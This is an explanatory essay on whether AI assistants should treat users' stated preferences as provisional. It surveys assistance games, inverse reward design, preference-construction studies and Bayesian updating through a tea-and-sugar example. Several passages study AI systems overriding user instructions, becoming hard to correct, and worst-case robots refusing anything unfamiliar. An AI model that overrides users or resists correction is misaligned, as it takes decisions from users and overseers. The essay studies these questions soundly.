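# Should an AI assistant treat a user's stated preferences as provisional?

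## What does it mean to treat a stated preference as provisional?

An AI assistant learns what its user wants mainly from what the user says. A remark such as "one sugar, please" is a stated preference, and it can differ from what would suit the person. People speak from habit, forget to mention a condition, misjudge things they have never tried, or later change their minds. This hardly matters for a single cup of tea, but when an assistant remembers its users and acts for them over months, one misread remark can shape hundreds of later decisions.

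An assistant treats a stated preference as provisional when it acts on the request now but lets later evidence revise its belief about what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for tea with one sugar. A provisional assistant puts in one sugar, but if the user sips, frowns and stirs in another spoonful, it becomes less sure that the user wants only one. A fixed assistant also puts in one sugar, but it treats the preference as a settled fact and does the same every time, even after seeing the user add more. An overriding assistant puts in two despite the request, because it expects the user to like that better.

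The fixed and provisional assistants make identical first cups but would respond differently to further evidence. The overriding assistant differs from both because it adds the second sugar, whether it is certain the user would prefer it or only mildly inclined to think so. Treating a preference as provisional is therefore a matter of what the assistant believes, which is separate from whether it obeys. An assistant can suspect that two sugars would suit the user better and still put in one, just as a waiter can doubt that a diner will enjoy the hottest curry on the menu and still bring it. Doubt alone doesn't justify disobeying a request, which would take a further argument about who should decide and how bad a mistake would be.

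OpenAI now draws these lines in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for models that go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand the intentions behind them. The Spec still rules out the second sugar. A passage quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) faults both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may mention that they might regret it, but it may not treat its own forecast of regret as the user's decision. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also covers how past conversations and memories should inform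 a model's understanding of preferences. These are aims, and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Belief, evidence and value

In this literature, an assistant's "belief" is a set of probabilities, one for each thing the user might want. In the tea example there are two possibilities, one sugar or two. The prior is the probability the assistant gives each possibility before it sees a piece of evidence, based perhaps on how other people take their tea. The likelihood is how probable a statement or reaction would be if the user wanted a given thing. "One sugar, please" is very probable from someone who wants one, and improbable but far from impossible from someone who would be happier with two. The posterior is the probability of each possibility after the evidence, which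 the assistant calculates by multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one. The posterior after the request then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence, such as the frown.

In this arithmetic, the fixed assistant differs from the provisional one because it gives "two sugars" a probability of zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero, so even a deep frown can't change its estimate.

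Probabilities alone are not enough to decide what to do, because some mistakes are worse than others. Utility is a number for how well an outcome suits a person. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli introduced the idea in 1738, treating value as internal to a person rather than as an external quantity such as money, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Tea with too little sugar has less utility, but the user can add more sugar, whereas tea with too much has to be thrown away.

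The assistant can learn more about what the user wants from clarifying questions and corrections. It asks a clarifying question before acting ("One sugar even in the large mug?"), which takes a moment of the user's attention. A correction shows that the result was not what the user wanted, but it comes only after they have had a disappointing cup. It can be a word, such as "bitter", or an act, such as reaching for the sugar bowl.

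### The assistance game

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the model under the name in its title. Fern and colleagues had earlier modeled an assistant that must infer a hidden goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment. In the 2016 model, the person is also a player and can choose to teach the assistant the goal.

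The game has a set of possible preferences, Θ, and a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives the value of the person's action a_H and the assistant's action a_R in situation s when the true preference is θ. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. Each tries to maximize the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. In the tea example, θ is one sugar or two, the person's action is what they say, the assistant's action is how many spoonfuls it adds, and the reward is high when the spoonfuls match θ. The assistant has no separate instruction to listen or learn, but it has reason to do both because it cannot reliably earn the reward without finding out θ.

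"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" responds to inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine watches someone behave and infers what they are trying to achieve. The paper identifies two flaws in using this method for assistance, both illustrated with coffee. The first is that a robot that watches people in the morning may adopt their goal of having coffee as its own, when it should only learn that they want coffee. Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a similar example on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. He said that a naive imitator of someone's morning routine would wash its own face, whereas a good assistant would have the coffee ready while the person washed theirs. This flaw is easy to repair by giving the robot the fixed aim of serving the person's reward.

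The more serious flaw is that pure observation leaves no room for teaching, questions or guided practice. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher, because an efficient demonstration leaves out almost everything that could go wrong. A better teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is and say what to do if the pot sits too long on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under guidance, even if its first attempts were undrinkable.

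In a second example from the same paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the robot expects two staples from anyone whose θ is below one third, and the person makes two staples. The robot now treats every value between 0 and one third as equally likely, with an average of one sixth. At that average, 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

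A person with θ at 0.49 is almost indifferent. To this person, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But a robot that assumes people simply make whatever they value most at the moment will respond with 90 staples, worth 45.9, when the mixed batch would have been worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 to inform the robot. People who know that a machine is learning from them therefore have reason to act differently than they would alone.

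A spoken request gives an assistant information about what a person wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats expressed preferences as messages from which the assistant learns. The paper also notes that someone who must choose between options they cannot rank may choose differently on different days. An assistant that treated each choice as a settled fact would mistake this for irrationality.

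An assistant that leaves some room for doubt may still be impossible for the user to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person stack blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, placing a block at the side is the person's only good move if they want the first shape, and one of two equally good moves if they want the second. The likelihoods are therefore 1 and ½. If the robot's prior for the first shape is b, its posterior after seeing the side move is 2b/(1 + b). With b at one quarter, the posterior is 40 percent, and the robot goes on to build the second shape. Whenever b is below one third, the person has no move that will stop it, even though the robot is uncertain and updates its belief correctly. The paper's remedy is a robot that interprets each move as one the person may have chosen in order to inform it,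 which makes the same move much stronger evidence of what the person wants. For an assistant that treats preferences as provisional, staying ready to learn therefore has to mean that something the user can realistically say or do would change what it does next.

The original game also makes two assumptions that often fail for tea drinkers. One is that people know their own preference. A user who has always taken one sugar may never have tried two. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and models a person who discovers what they like by trying things, while the robot sees only their choices and not how much they enjoyed them. It found that people who choose better on their own do not necessarily do better with the robot's help, because the robot learns more from choices that reveal what the person has just experienced.

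The other assumption is that θ never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets it differ from round to round. The paper gives efficient learning methods whose total reward, over many rounds, approaches at least 63 percent of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have received. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true. The guarantee covers preferences that change independently of the assistant, but not preferences that change in response to it, as when a user who keeps getting sweet tea starts to want it sweeter.

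An assistant's provisional belief about a user's taste for sugar may be wrong because the assistant misjudged a stable taste, or out of date because the taste changed. If the user frowns, that could be evidence of either.

### Russell's three principles

Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, turned the idea into a general proposal for AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He criticizes what he calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and build a machine to pursue it, because people seldom state an objective completely and correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from a textbook Russell co-wrote, in which a vacuum robot rewarded each time it cleans up dirt earns the most by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

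Russell's first principle gives the machine a single objective, which is to realize human preferences as fully as possible. The second makes the machine "initially uncertain about what those preferences are." The third is that human behavior, including speech, is the ultimate source of information about them. Such a machine would treat "one sugar" as evidence about its objective, whereas a machine built on the standard model would treat it as the objective itself.

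Uncertainty about what a user wants changes an assistant's behavior only if the assistant keeps learning about those preferences from people while it runs. Russell concedes that a machine that could never learn more about what people want could average over the possibilities and behave exactly as though it had a definite goal. An assistant that makes one drink and never hears back would therefore act the same way whether or not we called its belief provisional.

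Assistance games also differ, though less, from ordinary chatbot training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people rate highly. An assistant trained this way is rewarded for hearing "lovely, thanks", whether or not the tea is right. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the tea is right, and praise is only evidence of that. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant trained in an assistance game to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft without knowing beforehand what they had in mind. Its users rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. Minecraft is much simpler than a person's life, though, and Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis. They help researchers describe what a good assistant would do, but they are not a method for building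 one.

### Four separate questions

The three principles leave open much of what an assistant should do when a user asks for one sugar. How firmly it should believe the request depends on how often people who would be happier with two sugars ask for one. The assistant must also decide whether to obey. The first principle allows it to add a second sugar if it is confident enough that the user would be happier, so the case for doing as the user says has to come from how reliable that confidence is and from the user's right to decide.

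Asking first can settle a doubt, but answering a question about sugar every morning is a chore for the user. Even an assistant that is sensible about what it believes, when it obeys and when it asks can draw the wrong conclusion from what the user does next. If a user who asked for one sugar stirs in a second spoonful, they may usually take two, or they may just have a bigger mug that day.

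## How much does a stated preference tell the assistant?

People who ask for one sugar usually want one sugar, so an assistant that hears the request should normally become fairly sure that the user wants one. How sure it should be depends on what it already believed about the user and on how often people ask for one sugar when something else would suit them better. Such a mismatch can happen in at least five ways.

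### Five sources of doubt

The simplest reason the assistant might get a preference wrong is a slip or a mishearing. The user means two sugars and says "one", or says "none" over the noise of the kettle and the assistant hears "one". These mistakes are mostly random, so a second request for one sugar makes a mistake much less likely.

A request can also leave out a detail that matters. "One sugar" is a complete instruction for the small cups in the user's kitchen, but the user may not have thought about the half-liter mug at the office. Hearing the request again doesn't help, because the user will say the same thing until someone mentions the mug.

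A preference can depend on context even when the user has left nothing out. Someone might take one sugar with breakfast and two after a run. Each request is right for its occasion, and the assistant errs when it applies that request to another.

Tastes also change. A user who truthfully asked for one sugar in March may want none by June, while the assistant's record of the request stays the same. Some preferences become outdated faster than others. A person may avoid meat for decades but tire of a song within a week.

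Finally, the user may have had no preference about sugar until the assistant asked, and perhaps said "one" because it sounded like a normal amount. If the assistant had offered a choice between "sweet" and "unsweetened", the same user might have got two spoonfuls or none. The original assistance game assumes that people know their own preferences, which would not be true of this user.

### Preferences formed by the question

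*The Construction of Preference* (1995), by the psychologist Slovic, reviews experiments suggesting that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. Slovic quotes an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences fits the third umpire best.

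Some of that evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The riskier bet gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose between the bets, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. This is probably because people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

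The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result with an experiment designed around thirteen possible objections, but they found the same reversals. The effect also appears outside gambling. When people chose between two highway safety programs, 67 percent took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the program that saved more lives. An assistant may therefore learn something different by asking "which would you like?" than by asking "how much is this worth to you?", and the answers alone won't show which is closer to what the user wants.

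Arbitrary numbers can also influence what people say. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

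The students might have been unsure what a keyboard was worth, so Ariely and colleagues turned to an experience that people could sample beforehand. They played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second tone, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear tones of various lengths. The 50-cent group demanded about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for the 10-cent group, and the gap did not close over nine rounds. Both groups still asked for more money for longer tones, in a regular pattern.

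An assistant with a memory could mistake that regularity for a firm taste. Ariely and colleagues think that people remember their earlier choices and keep later ones in line with them. A user's first request for one sugar may have been close to a guess, and the next hundred requests may only be repeating it.

Many tastes are stable, which is a good objection to applying all this to tea. Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and gambles. He also reports that economists eventually made the betting reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A daily tea drinker gets plenty of repetition and feedback, though no penalties. Even in the keyboard experiment, more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above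 the lesser one. In another of the tone experiments, the starting figure changed the price people put on the noise but not how annoying they ranked it compared with missing a bus or having a blood test. The students seem to have had a better sense of which things they preferred than of what those things were worth to them in dollars.

The random-number result has also been disputed. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List reported what they judged a failed replication. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that its results were entirely consistent with the original. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, quoted in the blog post *Replicating anchoring effects*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review that pooled 2,601 measurements, found that starting numbers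 had a large average effect on judgments, but a smaller effect or none when the numbers were random.

Assistants, however, usually make suggestions such as "one sugar, as usual?" rather than offer random numbers. *Anchoring in economics* combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found stronger anchoring effects when the numbers were not random. None of those studies involved an assistant, but they give some reason to treat "yes" to a suggested amount as weaker evidence than the same amount volunteered. For a familiar drink, the stable-tastes objection seems mostly right, and an assistant can treat "one sugar" as a report of a real preference. It should be more careful when someone hiring a lawyer or planning a funeral for the first time tells it what they want.

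### Working out the update

Bayes' rule can quantify these doubts. Suppose an assistant meets a new user who might want no sugar, one or two, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A user who wants one will say "one" with probability 0.95, a user better suited by none will say it with probability 0.02, and a user better suited by two will say it with probability 0.04. The last two probabilities cover slips, habit and anything else that could lead a user to say the wrong thing.

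When the assistant hears "one", it multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.008 for none, 0.285 for one and 0.012 for two. These add up to 0.305. Dividing 0.285 by 0.305 gives a posterior of about 0.93, so a single request has raised the probability of one sugar from 30 percent to about 93 percent.

Suppose the user has ordered two sugars every day for months. The prior is 0.01 for none, 0.04 for one and 0.95 for two. The user says "one", as before, and the likelihoods are unchanged.

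| What the user wants | Chance of saying "one" | Prior, new user | Posterior, new user | Prior after months of "two" | Posterior after months of "two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sugar | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| One sugar | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Two sugars | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

This time one sugar and two are equally probable, at about 0.50 each. The request is about 24 times as probable from someone who wants one sugar as from someone who wants two, and it changes the odds between them only by that ratio. For the new user, the two were equally probable before the request, so the assistant ended up at 24 to 1 in favor of one. For the regular, the odds started at 24 to 1 against one, so the same request only made them even. The assistant can still put in one sugar, as the regular asked, but it has much less reason to expect that the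 regular will be happy with it.

The result for the regular depends mostly on the prior of 0.04, which the assistant can't read directly from its records. After months of identical orders, it may be almost certain that the user wanted two sugars yesterday. Its doubt about today comes mainly from the chance that the user's taste has changed since then, so the prior is largely an assumption about how often tastes change. If the assistant puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 and keeps the prior for "none" at 0.01, its posterior for one sugar is only about 2 percent, and it will mistake a sincere change of mind for a slip of the tongue. If it puts the chance at 1 in 5, the posterior is about 86 percent, and a single remark outweighs months of orders.

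The user's past orders can help set this rate. If their taste had a 4 percent chance of changing each day, three months without a change would happen only about 1 time in 40. The months of steady orders are therefore evidence that lasting changes are rarer than that. A prior of 0.04 makes more sense if it also covers passing exceptions, such as wanting one sugar today because there is cake with the tea, which would be little evidence about tomorrow's order.

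The likelihoods should also be checked. A person who has said "two" every morning for months is unlikely to say "one" by accident. If the chance of such a slip is 0.01 rather than 0.04, the posterior for one sugar rises from 50 to about 80 percent. An assistant that applies new users' error rate to a regular would be too quick to dismiss a deliberate request for something else.

Repeated requests help rule out random errors but not habitual ones. If the regular asks for one sugar again the next morning, and mistakes on the two mornings are independent, the assistant's probability that one is right rises from 50 to about 96 percent. But a user who would enjoy two sugars and asks for one out of habit will do so every morning. If the assistant counted each request as independent evidence, it would grow more certain of something false. Only a different kind of evidence, such as the user's reaction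 to a sweeter cup, could reveal the mistake.

### Written instructions as evidence

The same reasoning applies when a person writes down a goal for a machine. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, which the machine should interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly, traveling on dirt and avoiding grass. Her reward function works well on those two surfaces, but the robot then meets lava, which she never considered. If it takes her function literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

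Inverse reward design infers what Alice may have meant from the reward function she wrote. It assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behavior in the environment they are thinking about. The probability that Alice writes a particular function is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the value, according to her true preferences, of the behavior that function would produce in that environment. β is how reliable a designer the robot takes her to be. At β = 0 her choice is random and the robot learns nothing from it, while at a high β she is very unlikely to make a serious mistake. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over the things Alice might want.

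On a map without lava, a reward function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behavior. Alice was equally likely to write what she did whichever one she meant, so the robot stays as unsure about lava as it was before, even though it becomes confident about grass.

Suppose a user told the assistant "one sugar" in a kitchen where all the cups are small. The user might want one spoonful in any cup, or one spoonful for each small cup's worth of tea. Both preferences mean one spoonful in a small cup, and the user would say "one" with probability 0.95 in either case. When the assistant later fills a large mug, it can't work out which the user meant from requests made in that kitchen, however many there were.

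Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps had 5 percent lava. When the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. The method also helped when the robot had only raw readings that didn't identify lava. It did less well when Alice's function scored the output of a classifier that sorted each square into one of the familiar terrains. The robot then had to find a goal, in terms of the raw readings, that fitted behavior planned on the sorted map, and also judge how uncertain to be about it.

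The inference alone did not keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot that averages over the possible goals acts as if it had no doubt about the goal. The researchers therefore had their robot choose the route with the best worst case across the goals it considered plausible. But such a robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including, as they note, a giant pot of gold. A tea assistant built this way might refuse to fill a new mug. They expected that it would be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

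The model has two other limits that matter for the five sources of doubt. It treats the designer's errors as random, so it doesn't capture a person who always errs in the same direction, like the habitual one-sugar drinker. It also assumes that there is a true goal behind the written one. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes that the designer knows the true reward function "implicitly". That is reasonable for Alice, who would certainly have objected to lava if someone had mentioned it, but less so for a person who would have to make up their mind on the spot.

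### Goals the assistant hadn't thought of

Inverse reward design can find the true goal only if the robot's prior includes something close to it. The tea calculation has the same weakness because it has no row for honey. If the user wants honey, the assistant will divide its belief among zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar, and may become very confident in one of those amounts.

Conversation makes this problem much worse, because people can want things that no designer would have thought to list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game by replacing the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change as the person talks. In its example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", refines it to a vanilla cake for 12, adds "no dairy" when the assistant asks a question, and later names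 particular brands. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies. The assistant assigns probabilities to goals written in ordinary sentences, which a user could read and correct.

No one can calculate such beliefs exactly, so Ma and colleagues approximate them with a method called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue). After each exchange, a language model proposes new goals or refines old ones, including some that the user has only implied. It then removes goals that are no longer relevant and ranks the rest. In one version of the method, the model picks the most likely set of goals, while in the other it compares sets two at a time and counts each set's wins and losses. The assistant can act on a set that has won a high share of enough comparisons, and it can raise less certain sets in conversation. A share of wins only roughly approximates a posterior, and Ma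 and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal.

A separate test of the ranking step used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidate list was certain to contain the right answer, the tournament put it first every time, while asking the model directly succeeded in 56 to 63 percent of cases. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, every method's success rate fell to roughly a third, and the tournament was no help if the right answer wasn't on the list. An assistant's confident ranking of sugar preferences is therefore of little use if it hasn't considered honey as a candidate.

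In fuller tests on grocery shopping, simulated household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that used the whole conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. Language models did most of the scoring, though in a small check their scores for the groceries and the robot's actions closely tracked human raters' scores. Language models also played the users, each working from a written profile, so the experiments mostly measure how well an assistant uncovers existing preferences. They provide less evidence about people who are making up their minds as they talk.

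### What users leave unsaid

A request for tea with one sugar leaves out the milk, the strength and the temperature. The assistant has to fill in these details, and with a new user it can only go by what other people like. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this guessing mathematically. It starts from the observation that leaving things out is often sensible. Someone who asks for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree may slightly prefer an oak, but not enough to bother typing it. An omission is therefore some evidence that the user doesn't care much, although they may have assumed that the assistant would guess right.

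In the model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Each user differs from their group on each preference with probability p. The assistant knows how common each group is but not which one the user is in. It can ask about k of the preferences and must guess the rest. The user's benefit is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses, so each question reduces the benefit as much as a wrong guess does.

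Suppose that nine users in ten share the same tastes in tea and the tenth has the opposite tastes. If an assistant has three details to settle and always guesses the majority's tastes, it makes 0.3 mistakes per user on average. If answering a question is as much of a burden to the user as one mistake, the assistant does best on average by not asking. But all the mistakes fall on the tenth user, for whom the assistant gets all three details wrong. With thirty details, the average rises to 3 mistakes, and the assistant does better to ask one question, which reveals which set of tastes the user has.

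A strong prior again counts against what the user says, but this time it comes from other people's choices. The regular who suddenly asked for one sugar had a history of orders that made the request surprising. A user with unusual tastes may never have given the assistant any reason to expect the majority's choice.

Park and colleagues tested the model's predictions on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked, and treated each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking about four kinds gave the highest average benefit, but it favored people with common tastes. As the researchers gave more weight to the users who did worst, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten. They assumed that the assistant has exact data on how tastes vary across the population and that every user finds questions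 equally tiresome. Real assistants have less complete data, so their defaults may not even match what most people want.

### Same probability, different doubt

A single probability that a user wants something doesn't show whether it is based on that user's behavior or on group patterns. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that home assistants that act on their own initiative should keep track of the difference. They propose that an assistant also estimate how reliable its probabilities are, and whether any remaining doubt reflects real variation in what the user wants or too little data. Their paper sets out a research direction and reports no experiments.

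An assistant might be 90 percent sure that a user wants the lights dimmed because it has watched them dim the lights many times in the same circumstances, or because most people like dim lights in the evening. An and colleagues would have it dim the lights in the first case and only suggest doing so in the second. Which question is worth asking also depends on why the assistant is unsure. If it knows only what other people like, it might ask whether the user usually wants the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches the desk. If it knows the user's habits but not the present situation, it might ask whether they are working on the screen now.

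The even split between one sugar and two shows why the last distinction matters. When the regular asked for one sugar after months of two, the assistant was at 50 percent because it couldn't tell whether the request was a change or a slip. A little more evidence would probably settle which it was. Another user might have taken one sugar on half of all mornings for a year, with no pattern the assistant can find. The assistant would be at 50 percent for that user too, but seeing more mornings wouldn't change its estimate. An and colleagues suggest that an assistant in this position stop looking for a single answer. It could alternate between acceptable options, choose whichever is easiest to undo, or ask only when a mistake would be serious.

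An assistant needs a history of each user to tell these two apart, and that history can go out of date. An and colleagues therefore expect the assistant's uncertainty to rise as well as fall over the years, and they want the assistant to go back to suggesting and asking when an established pattern stops holding. They also want it to explain what its guesses are based on, for example by telling the user that it has never seen what they prefer when guests are present. The user could then reply "only when I am alone", and the assistant would learn when the preference applies.

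## When, if ever, should the assistant depart from what it was told?

An assistant that doubts a request still has to decide what to do. When the user who had taken two sugars for months asked for one, the assistant was evenly split between the two amounts. It could serve one as asked, serve two, or say something before serving either. A good mathematical argument supports sometimes serving two, but it holds only if the assistant understands the user better than it usually does.

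### The case for departing

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot should sometimes disobey. Some departures from literal instructions are uncontroversial. In 1970, "Do What I Mean" software was already correcting programmers' errors by guessing what they meant. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving.

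In the paper's model, as in the assistance game, the person and the robot share a reward, but only the person knows the preferences, θ, behind it. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot then chooses what to do. Each action has features, such as sweetness and strength for a cup of tea, and θ gives the weight the person puts on each one. The reward is the weighted sum of the features. θ stays the same throughout, and in the simplified version the researchers mostly analyze, one step doesn't affect the next.

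The person in this model is "noisily rational": they usually order what suits them but sometimes make a mistake. The probability that they order an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is how good the action would be for them and β is how error-prone they are. (This reverses the convention in inverse reward design, where a higher β meant a more reliable person.) If one of two possible orders is worth 1 more to them than the other, they choose the better one about 95 percent of the time when β is one third and 73 percent of the time when β is 1. As β rises further, that figure falls toward 50 percent. The formula also makes serious mistakes rarer than small ones, so the person is more likely to order slightly too little sugar than to order salt.

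Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows the order. Its autonomy advantage is the expected reward from the action it takes minus the expected reward from the action the person ordered. When the robot obeys, the two actions are the same and the difference is zero, so it can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

The ideal robot updates its beliefs about the person's preferences, θ, after each order and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. It departs from an order only when another action has a higher expected reward, so on average it never does worse than a blindly obedient robot, and it does better unless the person never makes mistakes. As it learns more about the person, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only the ones that are right. People who make more mistakes gain more from such a robot in the end, though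 it takes longer to learn what they want.

This reasoning doesn't always lead to a second sugar, because too much sugar is a worse mistake than too little. Suppose the right amount is worth 1 to the user, too little is worth 0.8 and too much is worth 0. If the assistant's probability that the user wants one sugar is p, and it ignores the small chance that the user wants none, serving one is worth p + 0.8(1 − p) and serving two is worth 1 − p. Two is better only if p is below one sixth. An assistant evenly split between one and two should serve one, which is worth 0.9 against 0.5. But an assistant that assumed tastes almost never change was only about 2 percent sure of one sugar after hearing the same request. For that assistant, two is worth 0.98 and one about 0.80, so it would override the user and serve two.

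### When the assistant has the wrong model of the user

The ideal robot is guaranteed to do no worse than an obedient one only if it has an accurate model of the person. The tea assistant that serves two will override people who have sincerely changed their minds if it underestimates how often tastes change. Milli and colleagues' robot has the same weakness because it assumes the person's preferences, θ, are fixed, so it treats a change of mind as another mistake. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, so it will be hardest to redirect after it has served someone for a long time.

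An assistant can also be unable to represent what the person cares about. Suppose it assumes that each spoonful of sugar either adds a fixed amount to the user's enjoyment or takes a fixed amount away. Then two spoonfuls are better than one if the user likes sugar, and none is better than one if they dislike it. No taste that this assistant can represent makes one spoonful the best choice, so it will never have a reason to serve one, however many times the user asks.

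Milli and colleagues tested incomplete models in simulations with ten possible actions and a person who cared about ten features. When the robot's model left out some of those features, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage, meaning how much better off the person is than with a robot that simply follows orders, could turn negative. This makes sense because the robot will treat an order as a mistake if its model can't represent the reason for it. For example, a user may ask for one sugar because a dentist told them to cut down, and an assistant that models only taste will conclude that they misspoke.

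Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still outperformed a blindly obedient robot and eventually reached the largest possible advantage. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot estimates θ by maximum likelihood, which means it ignores any prior and chooses the preferences that would make the person's orders most probable. When it has heard only one order, it will follow that order as long as some preference it can represent would justify it. A robot with a prior might refuse even a reasonable first order. The maximum likelihood robot can therefore obey for a trial period, ten orders in the simulations, and check whether it would have followed each order if it had heard that order alone.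 If it often would not have, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The assistant with the crude theory of sugar would fail the check the first time a user asked for one spoonful.

The maximum likelihood robot also takes the same actions however error-prone it assumes people are. Changing β multiplies all its estimated weights by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. The ideal robot's actions do depend on β, just as the tea assistant's belief in one sugar rose from 50 to about 80 percent when it assumed a slip was less likely.

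The assumption that people make random errors is doubtful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people depart from their own interests in systematic ways, for example by weighing losses more heavily than gains or misjudging high and low probabilities. An assistant can't learn both people's biases and their preferences from behavior alone, because the same behavior always fits several combinations of the two. Someone who asks for one sugar might want one, or might want two and reliably ask for what they don't want. The paper cites a result that even favoring simpler explanations does not rule out such perverse readings. An assistant can call an order a mistake only if it already assumes something about the mistakes people make, and the orders alone can't confirm that assumption.

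Milli and colleagues accept that people are not truly noisily rational. They still think robots should decide intelligently when to follow orders in the long term, but they want robots to "err on the side of obedience" until the models are much better.

### History against a current instruction

Assistants that remember their users already have to decide what to do when an instruction conflicts with what they have learned about the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) examines this conflict and uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases in which the assistant lets its accumulated picture of the user override the instruction without the user's permission. Such an assistant gives too much weight to who the user used to be, unlike a sycophantic one, which overweights what the user says now.

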